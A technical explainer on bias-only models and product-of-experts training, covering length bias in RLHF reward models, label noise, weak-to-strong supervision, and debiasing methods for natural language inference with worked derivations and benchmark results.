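# Bias-only models and product-of-experts training for removing a supervisor's systematic errors

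## Systematic errors in a supervisor's labels

In supervised learning, a model (the student) learns from examples labeled by a person or another model (the supervisor). Some of the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern in the input, and the student can learn that pattern along with the task. Bias-only models and product-of-experts training are one remedy. The developer builds a second, bias-only model that is given only the suspected source of error, combines it with the student during training so that it accounts for the error, and discards it afterwards. Researchers developed the method around 2019 for datasets whose labels were mostly right, and it is harder to tell whether it still works when the supervisor is wrong.

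The standard example is a preference for length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask raters to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts these picks, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Raters, including experts, tend to pick the longer answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed practising lawyers pairs of AI-written legal documents, one of which came from a prompt designed to produce excellent work. In 300 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document from that prompt 70.3 percent of the time. When the researchers had the other document rewritten to be the longer one and showed the pairs to the same lawyers again, this fell to 43.7 percent. Only twelve lawyers took part. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful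 analysis, so the drop may reflect real differences in quality as well as a preference for length.

A student trained on such choices can learn to recognise quality, length, or a blend of the two. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels record which answer won but not why. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied what reward models learn in practice. One of their datasets was WebGPT, which has about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Always picking the longer answer matches the human choice there 55.7 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Yet the scores of a reward model trained on those comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and in most of its confident mistakes it had scored the longer answer higher. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared,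 but accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, so the model had learned very little apart from length.

Larger collections of ratings show the same preference for longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people rated on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. No other feature they measured had a stronger association with the ratings, though the survey that asked participants what they valued did not mention length.

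Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often want detail, which takes more words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this difficulty by defining the error more narrowly. It varies the length of answers to school mathematics questions while holding correctness fixed, and counts it as bias when wordiness alone leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. By that test, some recent reward models have overcorrected and now penalise length.

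### Random mistakes and patterned ones

Suppose a rater picks the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, through slips of attention unrelated to the answers. Then 80 percent of the labels are right for any kind of pair. With enough data, a student that learns these frequencies gives the better answer a probability of about 0.8, so it is right every time if it picks the likelier answer. Suppose instead that the rater makes the same number of mistakes, but only on pairs where the better answer is much shorter. If those pairs are less than 40 percent of the total, most of their labels are wrong, and the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer as it sees more data.

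The effect of label errors therefore depends on whether the correct label stays the most common one for each kind of input. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found this threshold in experiments with images of handwritten digits, where networks tolerated even lopsided noise as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any other. Preference data behave similarly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a standard model of noisy human choice changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. Under that model, errors are more common when two answers are close in quality, but the better answer is always more likely to be chosen. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser, which the paper tentatively attributes to the extra samples needed for the noise to average out.

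In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped a random 10 percent of preference labels, which lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Wu then swapped 30 percent in two ways. Swapping the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping the most closely matched pairs nearly destroyed it. In that case, the smaller of the two models tested reversed its preference on 40 percent of pairs, almost as many as after training on coin-flip labels. Wu concludes that structured corruption does far more damage than uniform noise at the same rate. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the damage depends on which pairs are swapped, because the swaps on clear pairs were structured too.

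Random noise may also lead a student to favour long answers. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the correlation between Wu's reward scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Label noise is instance-dependent when the probability of a mistake depends on the particular input. Most of the theory of noise-robust losses and loss correction assumes that noise is not instance-dependent, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), but a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large real-world dataset, rejected this assumption. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that when raters' condition pushes their judgments in a consistent direction on certain prompts, a reward model will probably learn the shift, and collecting more labels will not reliably remove it.

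### The weak-to-strong setup

Studying supervisor error calls for a supervisor that is often wrong and a record of the truth to check it against. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built such a setting at OpenAI. Their worry was that people will eventually have to supervise models whose work they cannot properly evaluate. In the experiments a small model stands in for the people:

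1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label examples that it did not train on. For text classification, Burns and colleagues gave half of each dataset to step 1 and the other half to this step.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.

For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between supervisor and ceiling:

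$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched the ceiling model despite the bad labels. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. Because the PGR is a ratio, small changes in the student's accuracy move it a lot when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. One point of accuracy changes it by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, and by 0.5 when the gap is two.

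With plain fine-tuning, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap (a PGR above 0.5) on 22 text-classification tasks, but students learning to predict human preferences between chatbot answers usually recovered only about a tenth of it. Students therefore copy some of their supervisors' mistakes but not others.

In the same work, Burns and colleagues isolated the reason with a controlled experiment, training simple linear classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions. In one condition, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. In the other, they flipped true labels at random until the error rate was the same, and the student ended up much more accurate than its labels. In a related test with full language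 models, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and the students learned that error much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real small model.

Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear student trained with squared loss inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out some or all of the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The only difference is whether the larger component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it, and whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on the student.

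### Soft labels, hard labels and log-odds

A hard label is a single answer, while a soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", which shows how sure the supervisor was. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for text classification and preferences, and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the supervisor's single best move.

It is often easier to work with the log-odds, or logit, of a label: the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative,

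$$\text{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.1 has about −2.2. Probabilities of 1 and 0 have log-odds of plus and minus infinity, so a single hard label has no finite log-odds.

On the log-odds scale, separate influences on a choice can add up. The usual reward model relies on this, since it models the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer as the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose quality favours answer A by 1.0, while the rater's preference for length favours answer B by 1.5. The sum is −0.5, so the rater picks A only 38 percent of the time. Without the length term, the figure would be 73 percent. A product of experts, which adds the log-probabilities of two models, is an attempt to remove the length term when the two terms are never observed separately.

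### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

The technique was developed for a different problem, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise "The ferry left an hour late because of fog" entails "The ferry did not leave on time", contradicts "The ferry never left", and is neutral towards "The ferry was full."

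The usual training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, with 433,000 labelled English examples. The way it was made left regularities in the wording that help predict the label. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) lists the known ones. Words such as "not", "no" and "never" in the hypothesis often go with contradiction. When the premise and hypothesis share many words, the label tends to be entailment. A model that reads only the hypothesis still performs strongly, even though it cannot be doing the task without the premise. The first shortcut fails in the ferry example, where two of the three hypotheses contain a negation and one of those two is entailed.

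HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set for the word-overlap shortcut. It contains 30,000 examples generated from templates. The premise and hypothesis always have high word overlap, but in half of the examples the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The nurse thanked the driver" does not entail "The driver thanked the nurse", although both use the same words. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on MNLI in the ordinary way. It was right on 84.5 percent of ordinary MNLI test examples. On HANS it was right on 98.1 percent of the entailed pairs but only 26.7 percent of the non-entailed pairs, so it had learned to treat shared words as strong evidence of entailment.

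*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), one of the papers that introduced the bias-only model as a remedy, calls superficial patterns of this kind "bias". In this literature, "bias" means a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, rather than unfairness or a labeller's mistakes.

### Right labels and wrong labels

Apart from ordinary mistakes, the MNLI labels are correct. An example labelled "contradiction" is one, whether or not it contains "never". In dataset bias, a shortcut happens to predict correct labels, whereas in supervisor error the labels themselves are wrong. Both can produce the same correlation between a feature and the labels. Suppose we have two sets of 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, and the longer answer is labelled the winner 800 times in each.

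| | Dataset bias | Supervisor error |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is really better | 800 | 500 |
| Longer answer carries the winning label | 800 | 800 |
| Labels that are correct | 1,000 | 700 |
| Labels matched by always picking the longer answer | 800 | 800 |
| Labels matched by always picking the better answer | 1,000 | 700 |

In the first set, the longer answer is usually better. A student that perfectly judges quality matches every label, while one that always picks the longer answer misses 200. A student may learn the length shortcut because it is easy, but judging quality fits the labels better, and the 200 exceptions are labeled correctly, so a student can learn from them.

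In the second set, the longer answer is better only half the time, and the rater wrongly chose the longer answer in 300 of the 500 cases where the shorter one was better. The length rule therefore fits the labels better than the truth does. A student could fit them better still by learning both to judge quality and to predict when the rater will be wrong. Testing the student on more labels from the same rater would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes.

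The labels alone are also not enough to determine which of the two situations the student is in. Li and Cai write a supervisor's output as the true target plus an error. Adding any quantity to the target and subtracting it from the error leaves the output unchanged, so even unlimited data of this kind fit many different truths equally well. Separating the target from the error requires outside information, either knowledge of what the error looks like or some labels known to be correct. In practice the two problems may also occur together. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that both the weak teacher and the unlabelled data it labels often have systematic biases.

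People have already noticed length bias and can describe it to a second model. But a small language model's mistakes come from whatever it is unable to do, and nobody has a ready description of that. Burns and colleagues connected their work to the debiasing literature, which mostly deals with known biases, and called their own setting "a particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown".

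## How a bias-only model and a product of experts work

The method is easiest to follow when somebody has already named the bias, as with negation words and word overlap in NLI. The main model, which is what this literature calls the student, sees the whole input, while the bias-only model, or bias expert, sees only the biased features. Clark and colleagues train them as follows:

1. Train the bias-only model to predict the labels from the biased features, then freeze it.
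2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities label by label and rescale the results so that they sum to one.
3. Compute the loss on this combined prediction, and use it to update the main model only.
4. After training, discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

If $b_i$ and $p_i$ are the bias-only model's and the main model's probabilities for example $i$, the combined prediction is

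$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i).$$

The softmax function exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to sum to one, so adding logarithms inside it amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose a hypothesis contains the word "not". The bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model, which has also read the premise, gives entailment 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling gives contradiction 0.67, entailment 0.25 and neutral 0.08. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is much larger than it would be for the main model alone, and training moves the main model strongly towards entailment. If the correct label is contradiction, the combined prediction already favours it, so the main model changes less than it would without the bias-only model.

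The bias-only model can be any predictor that captures the shortcut and little else. For NLI, one common choice is a classifier that reads only the hypothesis. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their writing habits make the labels easier to predict. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs based on image captions. The premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker contradicted it by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". A simple text classifier that never saw a premise got 67.0 percent of labels right on SNLI and 53.9 percent on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35 percent.

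For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Overlap cannot separate neutral pairs from contradictions, so they made the classifier give those two labels equal probability. Keeping the bias-only model this simple also helps because it trains on the same examples as the main model, and if it could memorise them, the main model would have nothing left to learn.

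### Why multiplying the probabilities should work

Clark and colleagues justify the product with a derivation. Let $c$ be the label, $x^b$ the biased features of an input $x$, and $x^{-b}$ the rest of the input.

1. Splitting the input into two parts changes nothing: $p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x^b, x^{-b})$.
2. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b})$. The missing factor is the same for every label, so it cancels on rescaling.
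3. Assume that the two parts of the input are independent given the label. Then $p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b})$ simplifies to $p(x^b \mid c)$.
4. Bayes' rule turns $p(x^b \mid c)$ into $p(c \mid x^b)\, p(x^b) / p(c)$.
5. The factor $p(x^b)$ is also the same for every label and cancels, which leaves

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.$$

The bias-only model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$. The developer wants $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the bias, but usually can't compute it directly. For example, removing the words a hypothesis shares with its premise does not leave a usable hypothesis. Clark and colleagues therefore hold the bias-only model fixed and train the product to predict the label, so the main model has to supply the missing factor. The main model still receives the biased features, but if the assumption in step 3 holds, using them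 does not improve the product's predictions.

That assumption is strong. It means, for instance, that contradictory pairs with a "not" in the hypothesis are otherwise just like contradictory pairs without one. In real sentences "not" also changes the meaning, so it is both a shortcut and legitimate evidence, and the bias-only model will learn some of each. The assumption also fails if the main model can predict from the rest of the input when the bias-only model will be wrong. Clark and colleagues developed a variant for that case, the learned-mixin, in which the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each input.

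The derivation ends with a division by $p(c)$, the overall frequency of each label. Clark and colleagues left this out of the training objective because the three MNLI labels are about equally common, and because in another of their tasks, answering questions about images, they wanted to remove the effect of common answers anyway. Without the division, the main model learns $p(c \mid x^{-b}) / p(c)$, so it predicts as if every label were equally common. Suppose that in a task with two labels, 80 percent of all pairs are entailed, and a particular pair offers no evidence beyond that. The right probability of entailment is 0.8, but the main model learns to output 0.5. The omission is harmless when the dataset is balanced, but it causes errors when the imbalance reflects how often the labels really occur.

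### What the expert does to each training example

The effect on training is clearest with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Let $m$ be the main model's log-odds of entailment and $w$ the bias-only model's. The product has log-odds $m + w$. For an example whose label is entailment, Sanh and colleagues write the loss as

$$L = -m - w + \log(1 + e^{m+w}).$$

For an entailment label, the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m+w) - 1$, where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. For a non-entailment label, it is $\sigma(m+w)$. In both cases, the size of the gradient equals the combined prediction's probability for the wrong label.

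For example, a main model that has learned nothing yet has $m = 0$, and a bias-only model that gives entailment a probability of 0.9 has $w \approx 2.2$.

| Training | Label | Size of gradient | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the expert | Entailment | 0.5 | Towards entailment |
| Without the expert | Non-entailment | 0.5 | Towards non-entailment |
| With the expert | Entailment (expert right) | 0.1 | Towards entailment |
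| With the expert | Non-entailment (expert wrong) | 0.9 | Towards non-entailment |

If nine out of ten such examples are entailed, the expert's 90 percent is accurate. Without the expert, the gradients add up to 4.5 towards entailment and 0.5 away from it, so the main model learns the shortcut. With the expert, the nine gradients of 0.1 towards entailment cancel the one of 0.9 away from it. The main model then gets no net gradient from the biased feature and can only improve by finding something else that separates the nine examples from the tenth.

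The main model also keeps learning for longer from examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong. Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.993, which is a log-odds of 5. In ordinary training, that example would have almost no effect. But if the bias-only model is equally confident in the wrong label, the two cancel and the gradient is still 0.5. Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI contains such examples, because the main model depends on them to learn that the shortcut fails.

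### Fitting the residual

It is also possible to work out what the main model learns by the end of training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels. The bias-only model is frozen, so the main model has to make up the whole difference. As Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, put it, the ideal main model's probabilities are proportional to the label's probability given the full input, divided by the bias-only model's. With two labels, in log-odds,

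$$m^*(x) = \text{logit}\, P(\text{entailment} \mid x) - w(x).$$

The main model learns the label's log-odds minus the bias-only model's. This difference is the residual, as in regression, where one can fit a second model to what the first left unexplained.

If the full evidence makes entailment 95 percent likely and the expert gives it 90 percent, the residual is 2.94 − 2.20, or about 0.75. The main model alone then gives entailment a probability of 0.68, so it picks the same label with less confidence because overlap no longer counts. If the full evidence makes entailment only 60 percent likely, the residual is −1.79 and the main model gives it 0.14. The main model then rejects entailment, which is wrong for 60 percent of such examples on data like the training set. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the ideal main model picks a label other than the most likely one exactly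 when the expert gives the most likely label a higher probability than the full evidence does. This explains why the method usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary test data, where the shortcut still works.

However, if the full input determines the label with certainty, the label's log-odds are infinite, and subtracting the expert's finite contribution leaves them infinite. An ideal main model would then be right with or without an expert. The expert makes a difference because real main models have limited data and ability, and because some labels are uncertain even given the full input.

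The subtraction also shows why the expert's confidence has to be accurate. Suppose it gives entailment 0.99 on examples where entailment is right only 90 percent of the time. The main model learns 2.20 − 4.60, or −2.40, so it treats word overlap as evidence against entailment. If the expert gives 0.7 instead, the main model keeps part of the shortcut. Xiong and colleagues found that the bias-only models in common use were poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often they were right. They added a step that corrects the probabilities before the main model trains on them. Over five runs, this raised the product's accuracy on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, from 68.1 to 70.7 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 82.8 to 84.1 percent, nearly matching the 84.2 percent for ordinary training.

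The improvement on HANS is smaller than the spread between runs. The result was clearer on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia evidence, where a model can often guess the verdict from the claim's wording alone. On a test set where the claim alone does not help predict the verdict, calibration raised the product's accuracy from 62.0 to 65.9 percent, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.1 points.

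He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the method from this direction at the same time as Clark and colleagues. Their algorithm, DRiFt, adds the raw scores of a frozen biased classifier to those of the main model before the softmax. Adding scores and multiplying probabilities give the same combined prediction, so the objective is identical. He and colleagues also rewrite it as the ordinary objective plus a penalty on the overlap between the two models' predictions,

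$$\log \sum_k b(k)\, p(k),$$

where $k$ runs over the labels. When the expert has no information and gives every label the same probability, the penalty is constant and training proceeds as usual. When the expert is certain and right, the penalty cancels the ordinary gradient completely.

The experiments used three biased classifiers, all of which beat guessing on MNLI by a wide margin. One was a version of BERT that was given only the hypothesis (52.5 percent accuracy). Another added up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignored word order (66.1 percent), and the last used handcrafted features such as overlapping words, negation and difference in length (65.4 percent). The table gives the results for a BERT main model trained on MNLI. The HANS columns show the F1 score for non-entailment, which combines the share of non-entailed pairs the model identifies with the share of its non-entailment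 predictions that are correct. HANS has three kinds of trap: a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words in a different order, one that is a continuous stretch of the premise, and one that is a complete clause or phrase within it.

| Biased classifier | MNLI accuracy | HANS, reordered words | HANS, continuous stretch | HANS, clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
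| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Word vectors without order | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Handcrafted features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The handcrafted features did best overall, as expected from a classifier designed around word overlap. The hypothesis-only result is odd, because a model that never sees the premise cannot detect overlap. Two later attempts, described below, found no such benefit, so the result may be partly due to the large differences between runs that several groups have reported on HANS.

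Weaker main models lost more accuracy. The Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, fell from 72.2 to 56.3 percent on MNLI when its expert was the classifier that also ignores word order, because the expert had already accounted for most of what that model could learn. The gains were much smaller on a different test, which appends phrases such as "false is not true" to the hypothesis. BERT's F1 score for entailment on that test was 2.4 after ordinary training and 17.9 with the best of the three experts.

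He and colleagues also planted a shortcut by putting the name of a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis. In training, it was the correct label in a set share of examples and a random one in the rest. At test time it was always random. With a share of 90 percent, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while DRiFt with a hypothesis-only expert lost at most about 5 at any share below 100 percent. DRiFt needs some training examples on which the shortcut fails. When the planted label was always correct, the expert predicted every training example perfectly, so the main model's gradient was zero throughout and DRiFt ended up guessing, as ordinary training did.

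### Training both models together

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the bias-only model and the main model at the same time, which saves a stage. The two models may share a sentence encoder, and if the bias-only model's loss could update it, the encoder would learn to represent the bias. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore block that loss from reaching any shared parameters. The main model still learns from the product.

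They also propose an alternative to the product, the debiased focal loss. The main model makes its prediction alone, and the bias-only model only determines how much the example counts:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y,$$

where $b_y$ and $p_y$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the example's label. If the bias-only model gives that label 0.9, then with $\gamma = 2$, the setting they used by default, the example counts for 0.01 of its normal weight. If it gives the label 0.1, the example counts for 0.81. Setting $\gamma$ to zero restores ordinary training.

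They tested both methods with BERT on four test sets where a known shortcut fails. The bias-only model received only the claim for FEVER, only the hypothesis for the two "hard" sets, and overlap and similarity features for HANS. The "hard" sets consist of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
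| FEVER, symmetric | 56.5 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| SNLI, hard | 80.5 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| MNLI, hard | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| HANS | 61.9 | 66.3 | 69.3 |

Neither method is consistently better. With BERT, both lost little accuracy on ordinary test data, except that the focal loss lost about three points on FEVER. With InferSent, an older and weaker model, the focal loss raised accuracy on the hard SNLI examples from 68.9 to 73.1 percent but lowered it on the full SNLI test set from 84.2 to 73.5 percent. The product of experts did slightly better than the focal loss on the hard examples and lost only about four points on the full set.

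The benefit carried over to other datasets, though modestly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve datasets. Both methods beat ordinary training by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten of them. Neither helped much on the other two, which are parts of MNLI and contain much the same artifacts as SNLI. The researchers chose the strength of the correction for each test dataset using labelled data from that dataset, so these gains somewhat overstate the benefit.

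An expert for one bias did little about another. The hypothesis-only expert slightly lowered HANS accuracy, to 60.4 percent. Adding the log-probabilities of both experts to the main model's brought accuracy to 68.0 percent on HANS and 78.6 percent on the hard MNLI examples, both higher than with ordinary training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had less success with three experts. An expert for word overlap raised HANS accuracy from 63.8 to 71.0 percent, a hypothesis-only expert left it at 63.8, and an expert for sentence length lowered it to 59.5. The product with all three scored 61.5, worse than using no expert. The overlap expert also lowered accuracy from 73.9 to 70.1 percent on a test of misleading word patterns in the hypothesis.

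### Reweighting the examples instead

With $\gamma = 1$, the debiased focal loss becomes a simpler method that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline. It trains the main model in the ordinary way but weights each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the example's label. An example that the bias-only model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one that it gets wrong with the same confidence has a weight of 0.9.

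For a main model that has learned nothing, the gradients are then 0.05 and 0.45. They are half as large as with the product, but nine of one still balance one of the other. With two labels, the two methods in fact have the same ideal solution. One minus the expert's probability of a label is its probability of the other label, so the weights change the odds of entailment to

$$\frac{P(\text{entailment} \mid x)}{P(\text{non-entailment} \mid x)} \times \frac{b(\text{non-entailment})}{b(\text{entailment})},$$

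and the logarithm of this is again the label's log-odds minus the expert's. The same calculation shows what $\gamma$ does in the focal loss: it multiplies the expert's share. At the default setting of 2, the ideal main model subtracts the expert's log-odds twice. On examples where overlap is the only evidence and makes entailment 90 percent likely, it gives entailment a probability of 0.1. The focal loss at this setting therefore teaches the main model to bet against the shortcut, which fits InferSent's large loss of accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples.

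With three labels, reweighting and the product of experts give different results. Suppose a feature nearly rules out one label, so that the expert gives it a probability of 0.03 and the others 0.485 each. Most training examples carry one of the two likelier labels, and these all get the same weight, 1 − 0.485 = 0.515, so reweighting changes little. In its ideal solution, the unlikely label's probability rises only from 0.03 to about 0.055. The product divides out the expert's probabilities completely, which returns all three labels to one third. Clark and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, and the product did much better on it than reweighting. Xiong and colleagues show that weighting each example by one divided by the expert's probability of its label has the same ideal solution as the product for any number of labels. However, this can give a few examples enormous weights.

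A cruder option is to delete every example that the biased classifier gets right. When He and colleagues tried this with the handcrafted features, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5 to 51.7 percent. In the examples that remain, the shortcut always points to the wrong label, so a main model can do well on them by learning the shortcut in reverse. BERT's F1 score for *entailed* HANS pairs with reordered words fell from 67.2 after ordinary training to 10.0 after the deletion.

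On HANS, where the choice is effectively between two labels, experiments show no reliable difference between reweighting and the product. Clark and colleagues got 69.2 percent with reweighting and 67.9 with the product. Liu and colleagues used the same expert and got 69.2 with reweighting and 71.0 with the product. Over five runs, Xiong and colleagues got 68.4 percent with inverse weights and 68.1 with the product, but 66.5 with DRiFt, which has the same objective as the product. Two versions of one method therefore differed by 1.6 points, which suggests that differences of this size mean little.

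Later methods have not moved far beyond these scores. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) hides the words a model relies on most and trains it to make similar predictions with and without them. This method reached 68.6 percent on HANS, about the same as the figures the paper lists for reweighting and the product of experts, many of which come from earlier papers. Its advantage over those methods was on MNLI, where it matched the 84.5 percent of ordinary training.

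### A 2026 test on SNLI

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) applied a method by this name to ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters. The model's accuracy on SNLI was 89.10 percent, compared with 89.30 percent under ordinary training. It chose the same label as a hypothesis-only model on 45.00 percent of test examples, compared with 49.85 percent under ordinary training. Mathew interprets this as a substantial reduction in bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

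Even a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right, which was 45.8 percent of the time. Ordinary training produced agreement only about four points above this level, and the 4.85-point drop left the debiased model slightly below it. A fairer baseline allows for the main model's own mistakes. If a model with 89.1 percent accuracy made errors unrelated to the hypothesis-only model's predictions, the two would agree on about 43.8 percent of examples. Ordinary training exceeded this baseline by about six points, and the new method removed roughly four-fifths of that excess.

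Elsewhere, the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 percent, but the model used for the agreement scores cannot have been that accurate. Two models with accuracies of 57.7 and 89.1 percent must both be right on at least 46.8 percent of examples, so they would agree more often than the reported 45.00 percent. The lower figure is consistent with the results, but it would make the expert very weak. He and colleagues' hypothesis-only BERT reached 61.8 percent on SNLI, and in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words, reached 64 percent and BERT reached 72. Mathew's expert missed much of the information about the label in the hypothesis, so low agreement with it does not show how much the main model still relies on the rest.

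Mathew also reweights examples instead of using a product of experts. The method divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence, defined as the highest probability it gives to *any* label. An example therefore loses as much weight when the bias-only model is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. In the earlier set of ten examples, every loss would shrink by the same factor, so the net push would still be towards the shortcut. Because the weight depends only on the input, not the label, the ideal classifier is the same as in ordinary training. The weights can still make a small model use more of its capacity on pairs that require the premise, which may be why the agreement fell. Mathew reports better accuracy on 150 test examples with negation and high word overlap, 82.7 percent compared with 78.9, but the difference is about six examples.

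## Letting the model choose when to rely on the bias-only model

A product of experts gives the bias-only model the same influence on every example. This is a problem when a shortcut works on only some inputs and the main model can tell which inputs those are. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset called Dependent, made by adding one token ("0", "1" or "2") to the start of each MNLI hypothesis and another to the end. In 80 percent of the examples, the first token represented the correct label with 90 percent probability, and the last token was "0". In the other 20 percent, the first token was random and the last token was "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, so unlike the main model, it could not distinguish the two groups.

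When the first token is random, an unbiased model should give the label that token indicates a probability of 33 percent on average. The main model trained with the product of experts gave it 22.5 percent, so it had learned to lower the probability of whichever label the token indicated.

The reason is that the main model has to cancel the expert's prediction when the last token is "1". If the three labels are equally common, the first token indicates the right label about 79 percent of the time over the whole dataset, so a calibrated expert gives that label 79 percent and the other two about 11 percent each. But when the last token is "1", the first token is uninformative, and the combined prediction should start from one third for each label. If the sentences offered no evidence of their own, the main model would have to give the indicated label about 6 percent and the others 47 percent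 each. After training, the developer discards the expert, but the main model still makes this correction.

On the other 80 percent of examples, the expert is underconfident instead. The token is right 90 percent of the time, but the expert gives it a probability of only 0.79. The main model has to make up the difference, so it keeps part of the shortcut.

### A learned weight for the expert

The learned-mixin adds a weight, $g(x)$, which the main model sets for each input:

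$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b), \qquad g(x) = \log(1 + e^{v \cdot h(x)}).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer, which represents the input, and $v$ is a vector learned with the rest of the model. The softplus function, $\log(1 + e^z)$, keeps the weight positive, so the main model cannot use it to reverse the expert's ranking of the answers.

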